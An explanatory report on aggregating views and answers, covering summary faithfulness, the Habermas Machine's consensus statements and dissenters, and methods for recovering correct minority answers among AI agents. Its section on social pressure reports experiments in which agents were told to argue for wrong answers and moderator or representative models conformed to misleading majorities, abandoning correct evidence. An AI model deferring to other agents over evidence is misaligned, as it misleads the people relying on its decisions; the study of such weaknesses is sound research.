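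There is also evidence that extra steps can make summaries worse. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) found that summaries were often less faithful to documents in the middle of the input. Summarizing parts separately and merging the results made the summaries less faithful, and so did updating one summary as each new part arrived. Merging several summaries of the full input is a different method, but it also gives a model more chances to introduce errors.

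Shuffling has limited benefit even when a model only has to choose from a list. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) had a model choose among eight candidate database queries and checked whether it picked the same one when the initial order changed. The model picked the same query 23% of the time with ordinary shuffling and 33% with the best method tested, compared with 13% for random choice. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied LLM judges that pick a score from a list of five. Rotating the list spread any preference for a position evenly over the scores, but it clearly improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 comparisons with a fixed order, and clearly reduced it in none.

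Xu and colleagues told two models to give every video equal attention, but this did not reliably help. In one case, coverage became more even partly because the summaries of the first and last videos got worse. Asking for one summary at a time improved coverage of the weakest position in the order by 2.9 points with four videos, but reduced it by 4.1 points with two.

Rotating the inputs tests an aggregator for position bias better than just reversing them, because reversal leaves the middle of the list in the middle. Input order can also bias the faithfulness checker. Wan and colleagues found that reordering the source documents changed the accuracy of a GPT-4o-based checker by up to 7.8 points. They recommend checking the summary against each document separately, so that document order can't affect the result.

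## The Habermas Machine and its search for common ground

Shuffling the inputs can make a summary treat contributors more evenly, but it gives them no way to object to the result. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement for a small group that disagrees about a political question, collects the members' criticisms and writes a revised version. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

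The system is designed to produce statements that group members say they agree with. Members could agree with a faithful account of their disagreement, but they could also agree with a statement that doesn't mention it.

### Predicting each member's approval

Bakker and colleagues built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, described in their 2022 paper *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. It predicted how much each group member would like each candidate statement, then combined the predictions into a group score. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. Whether people endorse a statement therefore depends at least partly on whether it draws on their views.

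In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the full Habermas Machine, mostly on groups of five. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A much smaller reward model then predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner.

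The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements, which the members themselves rate and rank. The same voting rule picks the group's favourite, and each member privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements. Members rank these too, then choose between the initial and revised winners. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

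The reward model learned from rankings by earlier participants, split into pairs. It gives each statement a score s for each person, and training fits the scores to this formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring either statement, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. If the model misreads someone's opinion, it effectively casts the wrong vote for them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this could happen more often to people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to express their views. Members' own rankings offer some protection, but they cover only the statements that survive the simulated election.

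### How the voting rule treats the least satisfied member

Bakker and colleagues tried several rules for combining predicted approval, which ranged from a utilitarian rule that weighs everyone's approval equally to a rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that considers only the least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which needs only rankings. It compares candidates in pairs and counts how many members prefer each one. A candidate that beats all the others wins, and if none does, the method compares chains of wins.

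In an invented example, four residents want to close their street to cars. The fifth can't walk far and needs a car at her door. The table gives their predicted approval of three statements, from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Each supporter | Opponent | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Close the street to cars." | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| B: "Close the street, except to residents who can't walk far." | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 5 |
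| C: "The street should be pleasant and accessible for everyone." | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Each rule chooses a different statement. The utilitarian rule chooses B, because the exception takes one point from each supporter and gives the opponent five. The Rawlsian rule chooses C, which nobody dislikes much and which leaves open whether to close the street. The Schulze method chooses A, because four of the five members rank it above both alternatives. Rankings don't record that the supporters barely prefer A to B or that the opponent can't accept A at all.

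A rule can also combine the two extremes by scoring the group as (1 − λ) × average + λ × lowest, where λ sets how much extra weight the least satisfied member gets. In this example B, the useful compromise, wins until λ reaches about 0.69. Above that, the opponent gets so much extra weight that C, a platitude, wins.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) give a reason to use rankings anyway. Averaging assumes that one person's eight points mean the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If one supporter complained enough about exceptions to lower their predicted score for B from 9 to 7, B's average would fall to 7.8 and A would win. The Schulze method also keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes them all. Tessler and colleagues also note that designers could change the rule to amplify minority voices.

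Real groups are less uniform than these five residents, and many candidate statements already contain compromises, so the machine won't necessarily ignore a lone opponent. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the result will reflect that person's view.

### Experiments with more than 5,000 people

In all, 5,734 UK residents took part in the research. The main experiments were:

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
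|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure, three cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with and without critiques | 245 in 50 groups | Members ranked statements that used the critiques higher |
| Members rate one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | No change in group agreement |
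| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Similar endorsement and rise in agreement |

The human mediators were ordinary participants who received instructions and were promised a bonus for each winning statement. Neither they nor the machine used critiques in this comparison. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

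A separate group of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the amateur mediator's. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two in summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority view. The 56% is therefore evidence that people like the machine's statements, but not that the machine preserves dissent better than an amateur mediator.

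Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one member joining the majority adds 40. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

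Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Reading other people's opinions without a group statement had no such effect. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may be the cause. Reducing division is a reasonable goal for a mediator, but it doesn't show that its statement is faithful, because a statement that misreported the group's views could also change minds.

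### What the minority's extra weight means

The study's most direct evidence on dissent comes from embeddings. For each question, the researchers embedded a sentence that agreed with a proposal and one that disagreed, then drew a line between them. The position of an opinion or group statement along this line shows roughly which side it takes. They then estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority:

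statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight, w, was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a group of five, that is like increasing the minority from about 1.5 members to 1.8. The researchers suggest that the initial statements appealed to the majority, minority members criticized them, and the revisions moved closer to the minority's views.

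This pattern supports the critique round, but the measure can't distinguish recording an objection from avoiding the question. On a scale where the majority's position is 1 and the minority's is −1, the average initial statement would be at 0.42 and the average revised one at 0.28. A statement that took no side would be at 0, giving the minority a weight of 0.5, even if it mentioned nothing either side had written. In the street example, adding the exception and replacing the proposal with a platitude could both count as giving more weight to the opponent.

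The positions are also approximate, accounting for about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed with the proposals. They measure which side a statement takes, not whether it includes a person's reasons.

### What a critique can and cannot do

The best argument for the Habermas Machine is that dissenters see the draft and can answer it. People who replied to Canada's consultation saw the summary only after the government had published it. If the street's residents first receive statement A, the opponent can explain why she needs a car, and the system can then write statement B, even if no earlier candidate contained an exception. The experiment with 245 people supports this argument. Both versions gave members a second set of statements, but only one used their critiques. Members preferred that version, and the extra effort of writing critiques can't explain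 why.

However, dissenters can't block a statement by critiquing it. The revised statements go through the same kind of election, so the four supporters can still choose one without the exception. The published preferences for revised statements also combine majority and minority members, so they don't show whether the dissenters liked the changes.

The round also helps only people who take part in it. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a session on compulsory voting from the study's supplementary materials. Four of the five members ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped participating before the revision. The winning initial statement also proposed that the government encourage voting without coercion, which no member had suggested. Adding that proposal may be good mediation, but it makes the statement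 a less accurate record of the group's opinions.

### Agreement on vague statements

Vagueness is the main risk of optimizing for endorsement, as statement C illustrates. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, and its scoring rubric includes "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may win high support but deserves a low score for quality. The experiments showed no sign of a serious problem in groups of five, since outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those by human mediators. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

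They propose to scale up by merging statements in stages. For 1,000 residents, the machine would write statements for 100 tables of ten, then combine those in clusters of ten, then combine the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. But suppose 100 residents oppose a plan, one at each table. If every table's statement omits the lone opponent's view, no opposition reaches the next stage, although a tenth of the residents object. If the opponents filled ten tables instead, their view would reach the next stage in ten statements.

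Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested a system that builds a statement a few words at a time, searching for wording that suits the least satisfied member. To score a statement, they prompted a language model to write from each member's viewpoint and measured how improbable the statement was under that prompt, using perplexity. The score was the highest perplexity for any member, so lower is better. On three discussions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, the average score was 2.87 for their best search method, 9.67 for a version of the machine built by prompting a newer model, and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

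This is weak evidence that the Habermas Machine neglects dissenters. The researchers scored the search on the same measure it optimized, and the same model wrote and scored its statements. Blair and Larson suggest that the original machine's statements may have scored poorly because a different model wrote them. No people rated the statements in this comparison. Bland sentences also tend to be predictable, so vague statements may score well on perplexity. The researchers note that a search looking only one word ahead may select uninformative words that avoid commitment.

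### Endorsement without a record of disagreement

A clear statement can also hide who disagreed with it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models decisions that pass unless somebody vetoes them, as under the Antarctic Treaty. A member who doesn't veto may support the proposal or just stand aside, and the record of agreement looks the same either way. Suppose 100 decisions passed, and the records show that somebody stood aside in 10 and that everybody actively supported the decision in 20. Somebody may have stood aside in any number of the other 70, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

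The Habermas Machine collects better information than this, because every member privately rates each statement. But a policymaker who receives only the winning statement can't tell whether three or five members agreed with it.

Tessler and colleagues respond in their 2024 paper that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process. That is true, and "four of us want the street closed, and one needs a car at her door" might win everyone's approval. But the endorsement question asked whether members personally agreed with the statement, not whether it reported their disagreement accurately, so it doesn't particularly favor an accurate report over statement B or C.

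Some critics reject the goal itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* that Habermas did not want deliberation structured to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Members never speak to one another, which spares them social pressure but also prevents them from questioning an opponent directly.

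### When people lose anyway

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people the disagreement behind a decision increases losers' consent. They had 181 Americans vote on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told each of them that the decision had gone against their vote. About half first explored a display of other participants' predicted positions, with recordings of their experiences. In a separate comparison, about half had earlier discussed their lives and views with an AI interviewer.

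The display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Its effects on willingness to comply (0.34) and on feeling heard (0.29) were smaller and less certain. It did not measurably change support for the policies. People can therefore accept a loss more readily without moving towards the majority, which weakens the case for treating convergence as the goal. But no participants received a group statement, so the study can't show whether visible disagreement works better than a search for common ground.

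However, the display's effect on trust was much smaller among people who had given an interview, at about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted more negatively to losing. They resemble the Habermas Machine's dissenters, who have also put effort into explaining their views. The interview also made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, even though the researchers had fixed the outcome in advance. Feeling heard is therefore poor evidence that an aggregator has used what a person contributed.

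Other designers keep the disagreement in the output. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system for disputes over data centers in which two AI characters argue from the same evidence without seeking consensus. Some of its 15 test users found the characters simplified or biased. The Habermas Machine doesn't need to invent opponents because it collects critiques from real participants. It could publish each statement with the number of members who agreed and any unresolved critiques in the words of the members who wrote them, much as a court publishes a dissenting opinion beside its judgment.

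## Correct answers held by a minority of agents

A political question may have no correct answer, but many of the questions that people put to teams of AI agents do, and a wrong majority can outvote the agents that found it. An aggregator that always sided with the minority would recover those correct answers but reject every correct majority answer. Researchers can use problems with known answers to count how often each side is right and work out when overruling the majority improves accuracy.

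### Agents that share a mistake

The jury theorem assumes independent errors, but language models' errors are often correlated. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, point out that agents tend to share training data, biases from later training and misleading cues in the prompt, so several can reach the same wrong answer by the same faulty reasoning.

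In an invented example, each agent in two groups is right 70% of the time. Agents in the first group err independently. In the second group, one question in five contains a trap, and each agent gets these questions wrong 90% of the time. Each agent gets the other questions right 85% of the time, so average accuracy is still 70% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 85%).

| Agents | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared trap |
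|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The second group levels off at 80% because, on almost every trap question, a large majority of its agents answers wrong. On any trap question, a group of eleven has a 69% chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) of including at least one agent with the right answer. Voting discards that answer, and adding more agents of the same kind makes a wrong majority more likely.

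Yang and colleagues give a formula for this loss of information. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between one agent being right and another being right, then:

variance of the share of agents who are right = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the agents' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of the share of correct agents shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In the trap example, ρ is about 0.43, so the share in a group of eleven varies as much as it would among 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.43), or about two, independent agents. Adding more agents can raise this equivalent number to at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3.

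### How often the majority is right

Correlated errors make a majority less trustworthy, but the minority may still be wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions from six standard tests. The debate ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%). That rate ranged from 14% on a test of what pronouns refer to, to 47% on a test of common sense.

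The study counts the majority as right in the other 511 splits, or 74.5%. That figure is probably too high, because both sides of a split can be wrong. Given the study's totals, it would also mean that unanimous answers were right only about 74% of the time, no more often than majority answers in splits.

Yang and colleagues separate out the cases in which no agent is right. They gave three agents questions from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. Their percentages imply the following breakdown of the questions on which the agents disagreed.

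| Who had the right answer | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| The side that won the vote | 44% | 25% |
| Only an outvoted agent | 18% | 20% |
| Nobody | 38% | 56% |

Voting did badly on MuSiQue, but an aggregator that always backed an outvoted agent would have done worse. Choosing among the answers can't help when no agent has the right one. An aggregator can improve on voting only in the 18% to 20% of cases where an outvoted agent was right, and it has to find them without losing too many of the answers that voting already gets right.

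### Bias control and bias injection

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, tested a way of finding correct minority answers in mathematics. They used 220 competition problems and four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GLM-Z1-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. For every combination of three models, they collected up to three solutions per model, for a maximum of nine per problem. At least one solution had the correct answer in 83.6% of cases, but majority voting chose it in only 72.2%. Choosing better among the same answers could therefore gain at most 11.4 percentage points.

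To close that gap, the same models act as judges and read the solutions instead of just counting answers. Reading introduces frequency bias, which favours an answer because it appears more often in the prompt, and style bias, which favours a solution because of its wording or formatting.

Bias control tries to reduce both. It keeps one solution for each distinct answer, so an answer appears once whether it has five supporters or one. A model then rewrites every solution in plain prose, with instructions to preserve the reasoning, equations, final answer and length.

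Restyling helped modestly. With one solution per answer in both conditions, it raised or maintained the judges' accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons. The largest gain was from 65.0% to 70.7%, and the largest drop was from 63.7% to 60.9%. When Lee and colleagues removed restyling from the full procedure, accuracy on problems the models disagreed about fell from 63.4% to 61.3%.

The rewriting leaves much of each model's style intact. A simple classifier used formatting to identify which of three models had written a solution, with 94.1% accuracy before rewriting and 72.2% after, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its accuracy from word choice alone fell from 94.6% to 88.5%. Bias control also lists the answers from most to least popular, so a judge that favours the first item would still tend to favour the majority.

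Bias injection then uses frequency bias to test each judge's decision. The judge receives the solutions again, this time with two for the strongest rival answer and still one for the answer it chose. If the judge's choice was well reasoned, the extra solution should be less likely to change it. Lee and colleagues compared this test with three others on problems where the models had given different answers.

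| What changes the second time | Incorrect decisions that flipped | Correct decisions that flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.2% | 11.7% | 32.5 points |
| Order of the solutions reversed | 48.3% | 14.0% | 34.3 points |
| Exact copy of the rival solution added | 56.2% | 18.9% | 37.3 points |
| Different solution for the rival answer added | 59.8% | 19.1% | 40.7 points |

Injecting a different solution flipped 59.8% of incorrect decisions and 19.1% of correct ones. A different solution adds new reasoning as well as repetition, so a judge might have a good reason to change its decision.

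The exact copy separates the effect of repetition from the effect of new reasoning, because it contains no reasoning the judges have not already seen. It flipped 18.9% of correct decisions, compared with 11.7% when the judges answered the same question again. Repeating a wrong solution therefore changed about one correct decision in fourteen, although the longer prompt may explain part of this. Using a different solution instead of a copy flipped only another 0.2% of correct decisions. New reasoning mattered a little more for incorrect decisions, where it raised the share flipped from 56.2% to 59.8%.

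In the first row, judges abandoned 44.2% of their incorrect decisions with no change to the prompt, so most of the useful signal comes from the instability of wrong decisions rather than from the method. When the judges disagreed on a problem, the final answer was right 37.6% of the time without a second round, 39.2% with simple repetition and 41.6% with injection.

Surviving the test also doesn't prove that a decision is correct. On those problems, 30.3% of the judges' first decisions were correct, compared with 46.9% of the decisions that survived injection.

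### The procedure on one problem

One of the problems is to count the ways to divide a 20 × 24 rectangle into 4 × 5 rectangles, with rotations and reflections counted as different. The correct answer is 6. The side of length 24 can be split into strips of width 4 or 5, since 4 × 5 tiles can fill either. Six strips of width 4 give one arrangement. One strip of width 4 and four of width 5 give five more, one for each position of the narrow strip.

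A competing solution gives the answer as 1, based on the claim that any division into equal non-square rectangles must form a regular grid. The claim is false, because five of the six arrangements contain both horizontal and vertical tiles. But the solution presents it confidently as a standard argument, so a judge could easily accept it.

The two solutions come from the study, but the votes in this walk-through are invented:

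1. The three models answer 1, 1 and 6; 1, 1 and 2; and 6, 6 and 1. Majority voting would return 1, which has five of the nine votes. If every model had the same most frequent answer, the procedure would return it and stop. Here the third model's most frequent answer is 6, so the procedure continues.
2. For bias control, each judge sees one restyled solution for 1, one for 6 and one for 2. The judges choose 6, 1 and 6. A unanimous choice would end the procedure here.
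3. For bias injection, each judge sees the same three solutions plus a second one for the strongest rival to its own choice. The original vote counts determine which rival is strongest.
4. The procedure combines the two rounds.

| Judge | First choice | Solutions in the second round | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | One for 6, two for 1, one for 2 | 6 |
| B | 1 | One for 1, two for 6, one for 2 | 6 |
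| C | 6 | One for 6, two for 1, one for 2 | 1 |

An answer wins if at least one judge chose it in both rounds and more than half the judges chose it in the second. Judge A chose 6 in both rounds and judge B switched to it in the second, so 6 wins by two votes to one. No judge chose 1 in both rounds. If no answer had met both conditions, the procedure would have returned the majority choice from the first round or, if there was none, the answer with the most votes over both rounds.

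The original nine votes determine which answers the judges see, the order they see them in, and which rival gets the extra solution, but they don't count towards the final decision. If the reserve has no second solution for that rival, the procedure reverses the order of the list instead.

### Recovery and retention

Lee and colleagues' procedure solved 53.6% of the problems where voting missed an available correct answer (the recovery rate), and it stayed right on 98.4% of those that voting got right (the retention rate).

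They compared it with two other methods. Multi-Agent Verification has the models approve or reject each answer on points such as correctness and completeness, then picks the answer with the most approvals. SLM-MUX picks the answer of the model whose own attempts agree most often. The table converts the average rates into approximate counts for 1,000 problems. Voting gets 722 right and misses an available correct answer on 114.

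| Method | Recovered, of 114 | Lost, of 722 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0 | 0 | 722 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 46 | 79 | 689 |
| SLM-MUX | 13 | 26 | 709 |
| Bias control and injection | 61 | 12 | 771 |

Multi-Agent Verification recovered 40.0% of the correct minority answers that voting missed, but it kept only 89.1% of the answers that voting got right, so it was less accurate overall than voting. Correct majorities outnumber recoverable minorities by more than six to one, so losing 1% of the correct majority answers cancels the gain from recovering about 6% of the minority ones.

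The procedure also did better than voting when Lee and colleagues gave voting more solutions to count, which made voting cost at least as much to run as the procedure. On problems where the models had disagreed, voting was then right 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the combination of models, while the procedure was right 58% to 67%. The procedure also improved the final choice after debates and in Mixture-of-Agents systems, which blend answers in stages.

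Lee and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence concerns mathematics and models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Mathematics suits the method because a judge can check a solution line by line. A judge comparing two predictions or two readings of a patient's symptoms may find no decisive error in either, and its confidence under pressure may be a weaker guide to who is right. Larger models might also make fewer unstable mistakes for injection to detect.

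### Checking the step where solutions part ways

AgentAuditor, introduced by Yang and colleagues in February 2026, reduces what the judge has to read. It splits each solution into steps and merges similar steps into a tree, so solutions share a path until they diverge. At each fork, a model called the auditor receives the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with better reasoning. The answer at the end of the chosen path becomes the final answer.

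For example, one problem asks how many pizzas to buy for six friends who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the answer is 36/12 + 24/8 = 6. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before converting them into pizzas. Another multiplied by seven because it counted Kate, whom the problem does not list among the eaters. Each mistake is easier to spot at the step where the agents' solutions diverge than in a whole solution that otherwise reads well.

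The tree relies on embeddings to match steps. Embeddings can place contradictory sentences close together, so the method could merge "include Kate" with "do not include Kate" and hide the key disagreement.

The auditor also sees how many agents support each branch, which bias control would hide. Yang and colleagues instructed it to judge the reasoning rather than its popularity. They reinforced this by training it with direct preference optimization on pairs of branches, with the branch that led to the correct answer marked as preferred. The pairs included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so the auditor could not simply learn to back the minority.

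AgentAuditor raised average accuracy by about 3.2 points over majority voting across four ways of organising the agents and four tests. The gains were smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Learning when to overturn a vote

In June 2026, He and colleagues took a more cautious approach with Minority Sentinel, which keeps the majority's answer unless a small model built from decision trees estimates that the lone agent is likely enough to be right. The model uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by rating the quality of the arguments.

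Minority Sentinel overturned the majority answer in 48 of the 686 two-to-one splits, correctly in 39 and wrongly in 9. This added a net 30 correct answers across all 1,754 questions, raising accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the answers, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. Always choosing the lone agent's answer would have lowered accuracy by 19.2 points.

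The next table shows how each method treated correct majorities and correct minorities. By definition, majority voting would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Test | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias control and injection | Competition mathematics | 98.4% | 53.6% |
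| AgentAuditor | GSM8K | 97.3% | 65.4% |
| LLM judge | GSM8K | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | AMC | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| LLM judge | AMC | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Minority Sentinel | Two-to-one splits | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Two-to-one splits | 81.6% | 40.0% |

We can't use these figures to rank the three methods, because the questions and agents differ. Retention also looks better for bias control and injection because its figure includes easy problems that all the models agreed on. The AMC comparison may rest on very few questions. Yang and colleagues don't say how many had a correct minority, but scores of 81.8% and 72.7% would fit 9 and 8 out of 11 questions.

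Comparisons within each test are more informative. An ordinary LLM judge recovered only 6.7% of correct minority answers on GSM8K, so letting a model read the agents' reasoning does not by itself preserve correct dissent. On the two-to-one splits, GPT-4o recovered nearly twice as many correct minority answers as Minority Sentinel but lost ten times as many correct majority answers.

He and colleagues argue that GPT-4o failed because it shares the blind spots of the debating models. Minority Sentinel's greater caution may explain more of the difference. GPT-4o overturned 164 votes, while the researchers tuned Minority Sentinel to overturn few, requiring it to keep at least 95% of correct majorities. They did not test a judge that intervenes only when it is very confident. Some of GPT-4o's 94 wrong changes may also have been harmless because they replaced one wrong answer with another.

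The 1.7-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic as well, because the researchers chose the threshold for overturning a vote separately for each test, using the same predictions they then scored. A single threshold for all six tests gained at most 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 correct changes came from GSM8K, where the method made no mistakes. On the common-sense test, where lone agents were right almost half the time, the method recovered only 3 of 54.

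On the factual questions in MuSiQue, AgentAuditor recovered about 186 correct answers that voting had missed and lost about 80 that voting had right, for a gain of 4.4 points. An ordinary judge recovered about 147 and lost about 131, so its gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Whether AgentAuditor's losses are acceptable depends on the use, because replacing voting with it would raise average accuracy but make a system that people already trust get some questions wrong that it used to get right.

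### Social pressure on the final decision

In these methods, the solutions come from agents trying to answer correctly. Two other experiments from 2026 varied which agents were on each side. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) describes an experiment in which a moderator chose a remedy for a faulty smartphone after hearing from ten agents. Analysts, who had read customer reviews about heat and battery life, wanted to slow the processor down. Engineers, who had read diagnostic logs, wanted to fix the software. The researchers made a software defect the true cause, so the engineers were always right.

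They varied which group was larger and which remedy the moderator's instructions favoured at the start.

| Analysts and engineers | Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Moderator's outputs that backed the majority | Runs in which the final choice differed from the initial preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 66.6% | Not stated |
| 3 and 7 | Right | Wrong | 72.5% | 75% |
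| 7 and 3 | Wrong | Right | 50% | 100% |
| 3 and 7 | Right | Right | 97.5% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues present the second and third rows as evidence of conformity, because the moderator moved towards the majority against its initial preference. But seven engineers persuaded the moderator to correct a mistake in three of four runs, while seven analysts persuaded it to make one in all four. A moderator that ignored majorities would have avoided the mistake with the analysts but would not have corrected the one with the engineers.

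The table also suggests that evidence had some influence. Whatever the initial preference, the moderator backed the majority more often when the majority was right. These figures are rough because each row has only four runs. The researchers also report 16 judgments per set-up, which can't produce exactly 72.5%.

In a related experiment, seven agents that relied on popular sources and three that checked facts more carefully assessed a false news story. The agent that summarized their findings called the story true in six of ten runs. The result shows that a majority can mislead an aggregator, but not how often following the majority is a mistake, because the researchers did not include a true story that the three more careful agents doubted.

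*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) tested a representative agent that reads five other agents' answers and then gives its own. The researchers instructed zero to five of these peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools, and the researchers shuffled the peers' answers to avoid position bias.

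Five honest peers generally maintained or slightly improved the representative's accuracy. One or two misleading peers did little harm to most models, but accuracy fell sharply once three of the five were misleading. With all five misleading, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B dropped below 10%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, also fell sharply at three. In one case, the representative said it was following most of the responses, although the question contained enough information to find the answer.

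The length of a misleading argument and the capability of the model that wrote it also affected accuracy, as well as the number of peers. When one misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 10 points of accuracy on stereotype questions that contained clear evidence. Arguments from more capable models also reduced accuracy more. Neither result is purely style bias, because a longer or cleverer argument contains more persuasive content, and the experiment had no equivalent of the exact-copy control.

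The researchers call these effects vulnerabilities, which is fair when some peers are trying to mislead, but the representative did not know that its peers were doing so. Suppose five honest agents answer a question with ten options. Each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine options. If three choose one answer and two choose another, the odds are 0.7 / (0.3/9), or 21 to 1, that the three are right rather than the two.

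Now suppose that the five agents come from the trap example. They are still right 70% of the time on average, but all those who fall for a trap choose the same wrong answer. In a three-to-two split, the majority then has only about a 48% chance of being right. The votes look the same in both cases, so a representative can tell the cases apart only by checking the arguments or by knowing how the agents tend to fail.

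## Blending or choosing in Mixture-of-Agents systems

Minority Sentinel and similar methods choose among the agents' answers. In a Mixture-of-Agents system, an aggregator writes a new answer instead. That answer could combine the best parts of several answers, or it could leave out the only correct one. Researchers disagree about whether these systems need different models or just repeated answers from one good model, and about whether blending is better than choosing.

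*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design. Six openly available models each answer a question. In the second layer, each model reads the question and all six answers, then writes an improved answer. A single aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, turns the six improved answers into the final answer. Its prompt includes a warning that some answers may be biased or wrong and a request for one refined reply, but no request to record where the answers disagreed.

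The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's answer with GPT-4's answer for each of 805 instructions. Mixture-of-Agents had a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the leading single model.

### One model or several

In a smaller, two-layer version, Wang and colleagues found that blending answers from six different models gave a win rate of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for blending six answers from one model. They concluded that diversity helps.

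In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with nearly the same set-up. Their Self-MoA method, which blends six answers from the strongest model in the group, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7%. Blending answers from the different models scored 59.1%.

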